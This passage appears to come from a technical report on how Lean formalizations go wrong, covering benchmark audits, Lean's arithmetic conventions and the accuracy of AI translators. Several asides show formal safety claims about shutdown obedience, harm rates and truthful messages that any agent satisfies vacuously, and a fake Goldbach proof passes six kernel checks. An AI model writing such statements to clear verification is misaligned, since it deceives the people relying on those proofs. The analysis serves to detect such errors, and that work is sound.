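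Voss also noticed that the problem is false as informally stated. If α is −2 and p and q are positive, p/q is more than 2 away from α, while 1/q² is at most 1. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a benchmark of mathematical statements in Lean, separates misformalizations by where they arise. Sometimes the translator makes a mistake with an accurate and explicit informal statement, sometimes the informal statement is accurate but lacks detail, and sometimes it is not what its author intended. Repeated attempts to formalize another Erdős problem, number 978, led people to refine the informal problem.

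A single statement can contain errors of several kinds. One problem in the benchmark ProverBench is about integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. Its text gives the general solution as

x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x.

Substituting y = u + 2x turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that the correct formula is u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, so the source swaps x and u. The Lean version repeats this mistake and omits u = y − 2x, so u can be any integer. It also requires the formula to hold for every n, although the text can only mean that each solution corresponds to some n. Someone who compared the Lean code with the text could correct the last two errors and still have a false theorem.

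### Wrong types, wrong definitions and contradictory assumptions

Every variable in Lean has a type, and a slightly wrong type can make a theorem vacuous. One problem in FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 problems, concerns a sequence a₁, a₂, … such that, for every positive integer n, the sum of a_d over the divisors d of n is 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides aₙ. The Lean version assumes the sum property for every n in `ℕ`, which includes 0. In Mathlib the set of divisors of 0 is empty, so the sum for n = 0 is 0. But 2⁰ = 1, so the assumption implies 0 = 1. No sequence satisfies it, so the theorem is vacuous.

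A translator may also pick the wrong definition from the library. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention pairs that are easy to mix up, such as closed and compact sets, or continuous and differentiable functions. Some pairs are worded even more alike, such as "p is a zero divisor" and "p divides 0". A polynomial p is a zero divisor if multiplying it by some nonzero polynomial gives 0, but every p divides 0, since p · 0 = 0. A ProofNet exercise asks for a proof that p is a zero divisor if and only if multiplying it by some nonzero constant gives 0. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) reports that in ProofNet's reference statement, the version that serves as the correct answer, the left side of this "if and only if" is true of every polynomial when the ring of coefficients is commutative. A translator could make this mistake by writing "p divides 0" for "p is a zero divisor". The theorem then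 becomes the false statement that every polynomial can be multiplied by some nonzero constant to give 0. The polynomial 1 is a counterexample.

Mathlib has no definition of manipulation, so an AI translator has to invent one or borrow something similar. It might translate "the agent does not influence the operator's decision" as "the agent's messages and the operator's decision are statistically independent", because Mathlib defines independence. This condition would be too strong for most purposes, because an honest warning that changes the operator's decision would violate it.

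Contradictory assumptions can also come from a definition that has one unexpected case. In a problem from the 2011 Olympiad shortlist, W is an infinite word made of the letters a and b, and N is its minimal period, meaning the shortest distance by which one can shift W and get the same word back. The problem also states that N is larger than 2ⁿ for a positive integer n. An early CombiBench version expressed minimality like this:

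```
(hW  : Function.Periodic W N)
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')
```

The first line means that N is a period of W, and the second means that no smaller number is. But 0 is a smaller number, and Lean's definition makes it a period of every word, because shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged. The second line therefore contradicts the definition, and any conclusion follows. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print an AI-generated proof that applies the second line to 0, derives a contradiction and concludes the theorem without any reasoning about words. Adding the condition 0 < N′ repairs the statement.

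Now consider a definition of obedience for the shutdown example:

```
structure Moment where
  pressed : Bool
  running : Bool

def Obeys (run : ℕ → Moment) : Prop :=
  ∀ t, (run t).pressed = true → (run (t + 1)).running = false
```

A `Moment` records whether somebody is pressing the button and whether the agent is running, and a run is a sequence of moments. `Obeys` means that after any press, the agent is off at the next moment. Suppose the author's model of the world has no operator, so `pressed` keeps its starting value, `false`. Then the condition before the arrow never holds, and every agent vacuously satisfies `Obeys`, including one that would ignore the button. Unlike the CombiBench assumptions, the formula for `Obeys` is not contradictory, and it would be a real requirement in a model where someone could press the button. A reader can find the problem only by checking whether anyone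 can ever press the button in the model.

### Lean's arithmetic conventions

A function in Lean has to return a value of the right type for every input. Subtraction on the natural numbers must therefore return a natural number, so Lean returns 0 when the true answer would be negative. The Lean language reference gives 8 − 20 = 0 as an example. Division on natural numbers drops the remainder, so 21 / 5 = 4, and dividing by zero gives 0, so 5 / 0 = 0. Mathlib also sets division by zero to 0 for fractions and real numbers. These rules do not make Lean inconsistent, because they only assign values where ordinary mathematics has none. Cancelling b in (a / b) · b, for example, still requires a proof that b is not 0.

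The conventions become a problem when a translator writes a formula as it would appear on paper. Another FormalMath problem defines two sets, where a and b run over the positive integers:

M = {a² + 1} and N = {b² − 4b + 5}.

Since b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, N contains everything in M and also the number 1. The Lean version uses natural numbers and computes the subtraction first:

| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
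|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5, intended | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| `b^2 - 4*b + 5` on `ℕ` | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

M contains 2, from a = 1, but the Lean version of N does not. In Lean, N is a subset of M instead of the other way round, so the theorem is false. Writing `b^2 + 5 - 4*b` would have given the right values, because b² + 5 is always larger than 4b and the subtraction is never cut off at zero.

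Wang and colleagues classify such errors separately because the statement has the intended meaning on paper but computes something different. The same class includes precedence errors, where Lean groups a formula in a way the author did not expect. In Mathlib, `∑ e ∈ E, harm e + c` means the total harm plus c, so an author who wanted to add a penalty c for each episode e has added it only once.

A wrong type and an arithmetic convention can combine to make a theorem vacuous. *FormalAlign* (Lu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses deliberately faulty statements to test a program that detects them. One comes from a school problem about a cone with base area b = 30, height h = 13/2 and volume v = ⅓bh, where the task is to show that v = 65. The correct Lean version uses real numbers and assumes that b, h and v are positive. The faulty version makes all three integers. In integer division, `1/3` is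 0, so v = 0. This contradicts the assumption that v is positive, so any value of v can be proved, including 65.

Alignment claims often involve amounts of harm, rates and averages, so they are vulnerable to these conventions. A first example:

```
def NetBeneficial (benefit harm : ℕ) : Prop :=
  benefit - harm ≥ 0
```

Every agent is net beneficial by this definition. If the benefit is 2 and the harm is 1,000, Lean computes 2 − 1000 = 0, and 0 ≥ 0. The author should write `harm ≤ benefit` or use integers, where 5 − 10 is −5, as Lean's *Natural numbers* documentation page shows. Variables that are already natural numbers can stay as they are, because `(benefit - harm : ℤ)` makes Lean convert both to integers before it subtracts (Eltschig, 2024).

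A harm rate is the number of harmful episodes divided by the number of episodes:

```
def harmRate (harmful episodes : ℕ) : ℚ :=
  (harmful : ℚ) / episodes
```

Here `ℚ` is the type of fractions. An agent that has never run has a harm rate of 0/0, which Lean evaluates to 0, so it satisfies any limit on harm. If the statement used natural numbers throughout, an agent that did harm in 999 of 1,000 episodes would also have a rate of 0, because Lean would round 999 / 1000 down.

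A formal bound on expected harm can also hold when the expected harm is infinite. In Mathlib, an integral that does not exist as a finite number has the value 0, and expected values are integrals. Suppose an agent causes harm of size 2 with probability 1/2, size 4 with probability 1/4, size 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each term contributes 1 to the expected harm, so the expected harm is infinite. Mathlib gives 0, so a theorem that expected harm is at most 0.01 would be true of this agent. Mathlib also gives 0 as the least upper bound of a set of real numbers that has no upper bound, so "worst-case harm is at most 0.01" holds even if harm is unlimited. In both cases, the formal statement should separately require that the quantity is finite.

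Even experts find it hard to remember all the conventions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues correctly say that Mathlib gives 0 for the square root of a negative number, but they wrongly say the same of the logarithm. Mathlib uses the logarithm of the absolute value, so log(−2) = log 2.

### A misleading proof of Goldbach's conjecture

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For even numbers from 6 up, both primes must be odd. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately built a Lean statement that resembles this conjecture but is easy to prove. It uses the standard natural numbers and the standard definition of a prime, with no added axioms and no `sorry`. The only change is that it requires the sum of the primes minus the target to be 0, instead of requiring the sum to equal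 the target. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers gives 0 when the result would otherwise be negative, so the pair (3, 3) works for every even target from 6 up.

This reconstruction fits that description:

```
theorem looks_like_goldbach :
    ∀ n : ℕ, 6 ≤ n → Even n →
      ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ 2 ∧ q ≠ 2 ∧
        (p + q) - n = 0 :=
  fun n h _ => ⟨3, 3, by norm_num, by norm_num,
    by norm_num, by norm_num, by omega⟩
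```

In ordinary arithmetic, (p + q) − n = 0 means p + q = n, but subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so here it means only that p + q is at most n. The proof, which begins at `fun`, uses p = 3 and q = 3. The four calls to `norm_num` confirm, for both p and q, that 3 is prime and is not 2. `omega`, a procedure for simple arithmetic, then confirms that 6 − n = 0 because n is at least 6.

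For n = 20, the pair (3, 3) satisfies the formula because 3 + 3 = 6 and subtraction on natural numbers gives 6 − 20 = 0. It does not sum to 20, as (3, 17) and (7, 13) do, and the proof finds neither of those pairs. Karazoupis tested (3, 3) with ordinary integer arithmetic on 999,998 even targets, and it failed on all of them except n = 6.

Karazoupis submitted the misleading theorem to Comparator Live, an online service that runs several proof checkers, and it passed all six kernel checks. These results were correct, because the statement is true and the proof is valid. But the statement is too weak, because it follows from Goldbach's conjecture but does not imply it. Using more kernels protects against a bug in one of them, but they all check the proof against the same formal statement, and none can check whether that statement matches the conjecture.

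Reversing the subtraction would not help. The formula n − (p + q) = 0 means that p + q is at least n, and since there are infinitely many primes, two large enough ones always satisfy it. Requiring both formulas would be correct, because p + q would have to be at most n and at least n. Writing `p + q = n` is simpler. It turns the theorem back into Goldbach's conjecture for the numbers from 6 up, and the one-line proof no longer compiles.

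## Errors found in miniF2F and other benchmarks

Karazoupis built a misleading statement on purpose, but researchers auditing benchmarks for AI provers have found hundreds of accidentally unfaithful statements, some of which had been in use for years.

The best known of these benchmarks, miniF2F, has 488 problems from textbooks and competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Half are for testing and half are for validation, or tuning a system during development. Each problem has an informal text and a formal statement. A prover receives the formal statement, and its score is the percentage of statements it proves to Lean's satisfaction. Normally nobody compares the proofs with the informal texts, so a score of 80% measures skill at competition problems only if the Lean statements match the problems.

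### What the miniF2F audit found

Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, checked all 488 problems by hand. They found discrepancies between the informal and formal versions in more than half, and corrected over 300 Lean statements. They classed 16 statements as unprovable, 88 as "simplified" and 81 as "excessively simplified". These make up 38% of the benchmark, which fits their estimate that about 40% of the formal statements contained an error. Many of the other corrections presumably followed from changes to the informal texts.

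One of the unprovable statements comes from the problem of showing that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778 for a real number r with ∛r + 1/∛r = 3. The Lean version writes the cube root as `r^(1/3:ℝ)`. For negative r, Mathlib takes the real part of a complex root, which is half the cube root of |r|. If r is about −143.6, the cube root of |r| is about 5.24 and Mathlib's value is about 2.62. The assumption then holds, because 2.62 + 1/2.62 is about 3, but r³ + 1/r³ is negative, not 5778. Ospanov and colleagues proved in Lean that the statement has a negative counterexample. Their corrected version defines the ordinary cube root explicitly.

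A "simplified" statement does some of the prover's work. A 1990 problem asks for the positive solution of

1/(x² − 10x − 29) + 1/(x² − 10x − 45) − 2/(x² − 10x − 69) = 0,

which is 13. The original Lean version assumed that none of the three denominators is 0. The corrected version omits these assumptions, so the prover has to rule out the three cases itself. It can do so, because Lean gives a fraction with denominator 0 the value 0, and in each case the other two fractions don't cancel.

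Other statements omit part of the task. A problem from 2000 asks for the maximum of an expression in three whole numbers whose sum is 12. The answer is 112, but the original Lean version requires only a proof that the expression is at most 112, not that it can equal 112. A problem from the 1981 Olympiad asks for f(4, 1981), where f is defined recursively. As Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out, the Lean version asks only for the rule that gives f(4, y + 1) from f(4, y).

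The label "excessively simplified" also covers a statement that is mathematically equivalent to its correction. The problem asks for the distance between the two points where the parabola y = x² meets the line x + y = 1. The original Lean version has four numbers a, b, c and d, and assumes that (a, b) and (c, d) lie on both curves and that a ≠ c. The corrected version defines the curves as sets of points in the plane, which is more work for a prover. The correction makes sense for a benchmark, which has to get the difficulty right, but someone who only wants to rely on the theorem could use either version.

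### The two corrected versions

Ospanov and colleagues published two corrected benchmarks. In miniF2F-v2s ("simplified"), the informal text includes the answer and the Lean statement matches the text. In miniF2F-v2c ("competition"), they restored the original wording of the Olympiad and American Mathematics Competitions problems, and the prover has to find the answer whenever the contestants had to.

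A change can make a statement harder to prove but logically weaker. In v2c, the statement about the maximum lists the five options from the competition: the maximum is 62, 72, 92, 102, or 112. For a prover that does not know the answer, this is harder to prove than "the maximum is 112", but it is logically weaker because it follows from that statement.

For problems without answer options, v2c leaves a gap in the Lean file for the prover to fill with the answer. A 1997 Olympiad problem asks for all pairs of positive integers x and y for which x to the power y² equals y to the power x. A prover could fill the gap with "the set of all pairs that satisfy this equation", and Lean would accept a one-line proof. *Formal Conjectures* describes a similar mechanism and warns that Lean can check whether an answer leads to a valid proof, but not whether the answer is meaningful. The same could happen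 with a question like "under what conditions does this agent accept shutdown?", since "whenever it accepts shutdown" is a correct answer.

The corrected versions contain errors of their own. One 2021 problem has the answer 2 and offers options that include 0, 1 and log₂ 5, but Ospanov and colleagues print a v2c statement that lists the options as 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32. Ammanamanchi and colleagues later ran automatic checkers on v2s and v2c and certified eight faults in each, including three counterexamples. Ospanov and colleagues had said they had a formal proof of every statement. A statement with a counterexample can't have a proof, so it is hard to see how both groups can be right unless the published files differ from the ones Ospanov and colleagues proved.

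### Effects on prover scores

Ospanov and colleagues gave five provers the original and the corrected statements, with 32 attempts at each. These are the results for the 45 excessively simplified problems in the test set:

| Prover | Proved, original version | Proved, v2s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 21 (46.7%) | 10 (22.2%) |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 33 (73.3%) | 13 (28.9%) |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 33 (73.3%) | 24 (53.3%) |
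| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 37 (82.2%) | 27 (60.0%) |
| Goedel-V2 | 42 (93.3%) | 36 (80.0%) |

On the 36 excessively simplified validation problems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B fell even further, from 80.6% to 47.2%.

The overall scores changed much less. On the full test set of 244 problems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B went from 73.4% to 68.1%, a loss of about 13 problems. It proved 10 fewer of the excessively simplified problems and 7 fewer of the simplified ones, but it proved 5 of the 13 test problems that had been unprovable, for a net loss of 12 across these three groups. The same calculation for Goedel-V2 gives a loss of only 2 problems, but it lost about 19, so other edits or chance must also have affected its score.

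Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured the effect of impossible problems separately. They chose 20 statements with certified faults from four datasets, corrected them by hand, and gave both versions to two provers. Neither prover solved any of the originals. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2. Most of the problems were evidently still too hard for these small provers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also compared ProofNet with a corrected version in which people had strengthened weak statements, and the provers scored lower on the corrected version.

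The original test set has 13 impossible problems out of 244, so the highest legitimate score is 94.7%. *Formal Conjectures* reports that leading systems now solve over 99% of miniF2F, so they were presumably tested on one of the several corrected versions. Reservoir's *MiniF2F*, a page in Lean's package index, describes the version used to evaluate Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof. The maintainers of that version removed all known false statements and strengthened many others to match the English. Ammanamanchi and colleagues complain that papers often do not specify which version they used, which makes their scores hard to compare.

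### From 97% and 71% to 35%

An AI system that starts from the informal text of a problem, as an Olympiad contestant does, needs a translator to write the Lean statement before a prover can prove it. On miniF2F, developers had reported an accuracy of about 97% for the translator Herald and 70.8% for Kimina-Prover. If their failures were independent, a combined system should solve about 69% of the problems (0.97 × 0.708), but Ospanov and colleagues measured about 35%.

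They give two main reasons. The 97% came from an AI judge, but when people checked Herald's translations, they found only 66% correct. The 70.8% was the prover's score on the benchmark's own Lean statements. Many of these were easier than the original problems, so translating those problems faithfully gives the prover harder theorems.

Their detailed results suggest that a third reason mattered more. The 35% belongs to a different translator, Kimina's, working with a small version of Kimina-Prover. (Herald with the same prover reached 27.5%.) For the Kimina pair, the test results were as follows:

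| Measurement | Original version | v2s |
|---|---|---|
| Translations that people judged faithful to the benchmark's text | 90.6% | 91.0% |
| Prover alone, on the benchmark's own Lean statements | 65.2% | 59.0% |
| Both together, counting every proof Lean accepts | 60.2% | 62.3% |
| Both together, without credit for excessively simplified problems | 35.2% | 58.6% |

On the original version, the first two rows imply a combined score of about 59%, and the third row is close to that. The score then drops 25 percentage points in the last row, where people compared each proved theorem with the original competition problem and gave no credit if the theorem was much easier. On v2s, the same two systems lost fewer than 4 points at this step. Most of the loss therefore probably came from the benchmark's informal texts, which were incomplete or too easy and which the translator had translated faithfully.

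The same can happen when a team gives its translator only a one-line version of an alignment claim.

### Two audits of ProofNet

People wrote the formal statements of ProofNet's 371 exercises in Lean 3, which is incompatible with the current version, Lean 4. In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) inspected two conversions to Lean 4 and found mistakes in 118 entries, or 31.8%. The conversions changed very little, so most of the mistakes probably date from the Lean 3 original. Poiroux and colleagues corrected the mistakes and released the result as ProofNet#.

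*Ground False* (2026) found a much higher rate, with 204 of the 367 ProofNet formalizations it audited (56%) being unfaithful. Of these 204, 104 were also false.

The difference in method probably explains much of the gap. Poiroux and colleagues relied on people reading the statements, while *Ground False* combined human review with an AI judge and Lean checks of whether each statement is provable. A reader can easily miss that a statement fails for n = 0, or that a subtraction stops at zero, but an automated search for a disproof may find the error quickly. *Ground False* reports almost as many false statements as Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes of all kinds.

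The auditors may also have applied different standards. Both audits required the formal statement to mean the same as the exercise, but people disagree about small differences. For example, the Lean version of the exercise about linear maps omits "finite-dimensional", and one auditor might accept the more general theorem while another might reject it.

*SemantEq* (2026) contains some evidence that first judgments of whether a translation is faithful tend to be lenient. Poiroux and colleagues had published 3,752 machine translations of ProofNet exercises, each with a human verdict on whether it was faithful. To prepare a test of equivalence checkers, *SemantEq* reviewed the translations in the test portion that had a positive verdict and changed 102 of the verdicts to negative. It did not review the negative verdicts in the same way, so this does not show that the original labels were biased.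 It also judged whether each translation was equivalent to the reference statement, which is slightly different from whether it matches the exercise.

*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) describes 85 pairs of informal and formal texts that are faithful on one reading and unfaithful on another, where the surrounding material determines which reading is right. An auditor who sees only the exercise may therefore judge such a pair differently from one who has also read the chapter's definitions.

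The number of false statements is the most reliable part of the *Ground False* count, because a statement is false if Lean accepts a disproof, regardless of how anyone judges the translation. The other 100 depend more on judgment, and a third audit would probably produce a somewhat different number.

### Warnings in thirteen datasets

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran their checkers on miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench, ProverBench and various later versions of them, 13 datasets in all. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, most of which are only warnings. For example, a checker may warn about a division because it cannot prove from the theorem's assumptions that the divisor is not 0. The paper counts 398 findings as mechanically certified, for instance by a counterexample or by a proof that the assumptions contradict each other.

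Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that dividing either number by the number of problems does not give an error rate. The datasets overlap. Seven are versions of miniF2F, and two of those contain the same statements in different packaging, so each of their 74 findings counts twice. Some warnings are also false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues labelled a sample of 55 ProverBench warnings by hand and found that 13 were harmless.

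Half of the certified findings, 199 in all, are statements that ProverBench's files declare as axioms. These are not translation errors in the usual sense. One such axiom is that −a/(1 + a) is greater than −1 whenever a is greater than −1. This is correct, because −a/(1 + a) equals 1/(1 + a) − 1. Declaring it as an axiom is still bad practice, since nothing guarantees that other statements declared this way are correct. Of the other 199 findings, 141 come from the full FormalMath dataset.

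The checkers also miss many faults. They certified only 5 in the older Lean 4 version of ProofNet and 1 in ProofNet#, whereas the *Ground False* audit found 104 false statements in ProofNet. Even if that audit used a slightly different version, the checkers' failure to find a fault is weak evidence that a statement is right. They also cannot detect a statement that is true and well behaved but formalizes the wrong claim.

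### Corrections in Formal Conjectures

Formal Conjectures is a public collection of research-level statements, many of them open problems, that its contributors keep correcting. Browning and colleagues report that on October 2, 2026 it had 3,604 formalized statements and that its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalizations. The project's own paper reports 7,559 statements and 291 corrected misformalizations. The paper's statement count includes thousands of small supporting statements, which probably explains part of the difference, and the two sources may count fixes differently.

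Neither pair of numbers gives an error rate, because one fix can repair several statements, one statement may need several fixes, and the counts leave out undiscovered errors. The Formal Conjectures team's audit is more informative because it used a fixed sample of 100 statements, which the team had frozen for testing provers. Half were solved research problems, and most of the rest were simple tests of definitions. At least 14 were unfaithful. Seven had a slightly different meaning but were no easier than intended, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than the claim. The project requires people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics to review every contribution, so these errors got past reviewers.

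Of the 291 corrected misformalizations, 252 (87%) arose in translating accurate, explicit informal statements, and only 16 came from errors in the source. In one translation error, the informal definition required all the coefficients of a polynomial to be odd. The Lean version also applied this to the infinitely many coefficients above the polynomial's degree, which are all 0, so no polynomial satisfied the definition.

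These proportions cover only the errors that somebody noticed. AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements in the collection, which exposes false statements and surprisingly easy ones. If the formal version of an open problem is slightly too weak but still very hard, the error could go unnoticed for a long time.

### What the rates mean for an alignment claim

The error rates for miniF2F and ProofNet do not predict how often a current AI system mistranslates a claim, because people wrote those statements by hand several years ago for an older version of Lean. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) reports an automatic test of 626 problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had formalized. Each problem should have exactly one answer, so if a prover can prove two different answers, the formal statement must be wrong. The test flagged 1.8% of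 the problems, but it misses any wrong statement for which only one answer can be proved, so the true error rate may be considerably higher.

Statements written by hand also contain errors. Mathematicians wrote and reviewed every statement in the AnnalsChallenge project, but a later AI audit found mistakes in 11 of 50. *Ground False* applied the same procedure to six other benchmarks and found that the share of unfaithful statements ranged from 4.8% to 60.0%. It attributes a benchmark's overall quality mainly to how its curators worked, which is somewhat encouraging for an alignment team because it can choose its own methods.

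Someone who already has a proof can leave false statements out of the error rate, because no sound kernel accepts a proof of one. In the *Ground False* audit, 263 of the 367 ProofNet statements were not false, and 100 of those, or 38%, were unfaithful. Some of the 100 may be stronger than the exercise, and proving a stronger statement also proves the exercise. In the Formal Conjectures sample, 3 of the 96 statements left after removing the 4 unprovable ones are weaker than intended. For a safety claim, the most relevant rate is the share of weak statements among the provable ones, but few audits report it.

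None of these audits included alignment claims, whose formal statements could contain more or fewer errors than benchmark problems do. Most benchmark problems are a few lines long and rely on Mathlib's reviewed definitions, whereas an alignment claim needs new definitions that can themselves be wrong. But a team with one important claim can spend weeks on a single statement, which nobody could do for each of the 5,560 problems in FormalMath.

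An alignment team will also have less help finding its errors. The problems in miniF2F have published solutions, and many research groups had tested provers on them for about four years before Ospanov and colleagues published their audit. A new alignment claim has no such solution, and perhaps only a handful of people will ever read the Lean file.

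## How accurately AI systems translate statements now

Newer experiments measure directly how often AI systems mistranslate a statement. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) tested AI systems on 227 university-level statements from four open textbooks on algebra, topology, real analysis and complex analysis. Each system had to write the statements in Lean but did not have to prove them. The textbooks contain no Lean code, so there were no reference statements to compare the output with.

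Zhang and colleagues accept an output if it compiles and two AI judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both give it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the textbook's meaning. AI judges make mistakes, but a human expert who read a random sample of accepted outputs agreed with 67 of 70 (95.7%). The table covers five of the systems. The gap is the share that compiles minus the share accepted, in percentage points. GPT-5.2 was the only judge for the last two systems.

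| System | Compiles | Accepted | Gap | Translation errors within the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herald, a specialized translator | 21.6% | 10.1% | 11.5 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.2, one attempt without tools | 23.8% | 19.8% | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 29.5 | 23.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt without tools | 94.3% | 83.3% | 11.0 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt without tools | 96.0% | 83.3% | 12.8 | 1.3 |

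The GPT-5.2 agent works in a loop in which it can get a draft from Herald, look up names in Mathlib and on the web, and compile its draft to see Lean's error messages. It produced 198 statements that compile, and the acceptance rule rejected 67 of them. Three people read all 67 and, by majority vote, judged 54 unfaithful (23.8% of the 227 statements) and 13 faithful. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 30% of the agent's compiling statements are unfaithful, allowing for a few errors among the accepted ones.

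### Why compiler feedback does not fix the meaning

Zhang and colleagues ran the agent with every combination of tools to find out which ones produce the gap. Without any tools, 54 statements compiled and the judges accepted 45 of them. With compiler feedback alone, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. Feedback nearly tripled the number of accepted statements, but it also raised the number of compiled statements that the judges rejected, from 9 to 76.

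Lean's error messages are about syntax, names and types. If a draft has the right meaning but a type error, the agent can find the correct expression, or it can delete or replace whatever caused the error. Lean accepts both repairs. In this experiment, a run ended as soon as Lean reported success. The agent was instructed to check the meaning first, but nothing enforced that. *Sage* (2026) lists dropped constraints and vacuous placeholders among the faults that compiler messages cannot reveal.

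One of the confirmed errors concerns logarithms of functions. Let g be a complex analytic function on a connected open region Z. The textbook claim is that g has an analytic logarithm exactly when two conditions hold: g is never 0, and g turns every loop in Z into a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing 0. The agent wrote the condition on loops roughly like this:

```
∀ x : Z, ∀ γ : Path x x,
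  ∃ γ₀ : Path (g x) (g x), Path.Homotopic γ₀ (Path.refl _)
```

`Path x x` is a loop that starts and ends at x, `Path.refl` is the constant loop, which stays at one point, and `Homotopic` means that one loop can deform continuously into the other. The code introduces the loop γ but never uses it again. It requires only that some loop γ₀ at g(x) can shrink to a point, which is always true because γ₀ can be the constant loop. The theorem therefore states that g has a logarithm whenever it is never 0. This is false for g(z) = z on the plane without 0, because a logarithm would have to change by 2πi on each trip around 0.

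A faithful version has to mention the image of γ under g, and Lean then requires a proof that this image is a continuous path avoiding 0. The agent's version leaves out γ and so needs no such proof, which is presumably why it compiled.

An attempted proof would expose this error, but it would not expose the same error in the conclusion of a safety theorem. Suppose the claim is that every message the agent sends is true. If the Lean version requires only that for every message the agent sends, there is a true message, then any agent satisfies it, including one that lies.

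Letting the agent search as well as compile reduced the number of statements that compiled but failed the judges from 76 to 57, and slightly raised the number accepted, from 127 to 132. Among runs with compiler feedback, the judges accepted 82.9% of those that took one or two steps, but only 11.5% of the 157 that took 19 to 24. Part of this drop occurs because an agent that never gets its draft to compile keeps going until it runs out of steps. But only 111 runs with feedback ended without compiling, and even if all of them were among the 157 longest, the judges accepted only 18 of the other 46. A team that lets an AI system translate its claim should keep the log of the run and be wary of a statement that compiled only after many repairs.

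### Two newer models

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did much better. Each got one attempt per statement without tools, and GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted 189 of the 227 translations from each. It accepted only 47 of its own under the same conditions. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 statements from the two newer models that compiled. Claude Opus 5.5 and another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reviewed these rejections and classified only 4 as translation errors. They attributed 32 to mistakes by the judge, 11 to defective textbook statements, and 7 to both. Nine of the judge's inconsistencies can be confirmed without trusting the reviewers, because GPT-5.2 accepted one model's version and rejected the other's, although Lean can prove the two equivalent.

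Claude Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work, and in an earlier comparison with human verdicts the same procedure missed about one error in six. Nobody reviewed the 189 accepted statements from each model, which is a larger source of uncertainty. If 4.3% of them were wrong, as in the expert's sample of the older agent's output, each model would have about 8 more errors. The true number is probably smaller, because a better translator leaves fewer errors for the judge to miss. Both models seem likely to have an error rate between 1% and 5% of compiling statements on this material. The textbooks are public, so the models may have seen these statements in training.

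The remaining errors can be hard to see. In the clearest example, Claude Opus 5.5 had to express in Lean the number of groups of a certain kind with n elements, counting groups with the same structure as one. Lean fills in details that the writer leaves out, and here it used the standard multiplication on the n-element type for every group. All the groups then had the same structure, so the count was always 1, even though there are two such groups with four elements. The code does not show which multiplication Lean used, so a reader would have to know this already to notice the error.

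The two models also differ on textbook statements that are false as printed because an assumption is missing. In three such cases, Claude Opus 5.5 added the assumption, while GPT-6 Astra translated the text literally. Adding it is sensible for an exercise, but if a translator adds an assumption to an alignment claim without saying so, the team may prove a weaker theorem than the one it announces. The instructions should therefore require the translator to report every assumption it adds.

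### Graduate mathematics and new definitions

*MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) collects about 52,000 definitions, theorems, exercises, examples and proofs from 103 graduate textbooks. A translation counts as correct if it compiles and an AI judge, CriticLean, finds it faithful. ReForm, a specialized translator with 8 billion parameters, did best on statements, getting 9.8% right. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b did best on definitions, getting 16.7% right. On about 700 items that depend on the longest chains of earlier definitions, the same model got 2.6% right.

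Nobody could have relied on most of these failed outputs, because they did not compile. Among the outputs that did compile, the judge rated 58.5% of gpt-oss-120b's definitions as faithful, but only 17.8% of its translations of the 700 hard items. Patel and colleagues did not test a leading commercial model as a translator, and their judge agreed with human labels in only 75% to 80% of graduate-level cases, so the absolute numbers are out of date and somewhat uncertain. The finding that translations get worse as a concept depends on more layers of definitions will probably hold for longer.

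The models did better on definitions that already exist in Mathlib, getting 27.9% correct compared with 16.8% for the others. They have probably seen Mathlib in training and may be recalling those definitions rather than translating them. The two percentages cannot average to 16.7% and fit better with the overall rate of 20.3% that the paper also mentions, so only the comparison between them is usable.

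When a concept was missing, gpt-oss-120b sometimes avoided defining it. Kuratowski's theorem states that a graph can be drawn in the plane without crossings exactly when it does not contain either of two particular graphs, in a certain sense of "contain". The model's version begins like this:

```
variable (Planar : Graph → Prop)
variable (minor : Graph → Graph → Prop)
```

These lines declare `Planar` as an arbitrary property of graphs and `minor`, the word for containment, as an arbitrary relation. The theorem then covers every property and every relation, so it is false, even though it compiles and its names look right. In an alignment file, `variable (Resists : Agent → Prop)` would likewise declare an arbitrary property of agents instead of defining resistance.

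Accuracy falls on harder material even when people do the grading. *MathForm* (2026) describes a specialized translator with 8 billion parameters. By the stricter of two measures, human experts passed 76.7% of its translations for one set of algebra problems and 42% for a harder set.

### An audit of statements that had proofs

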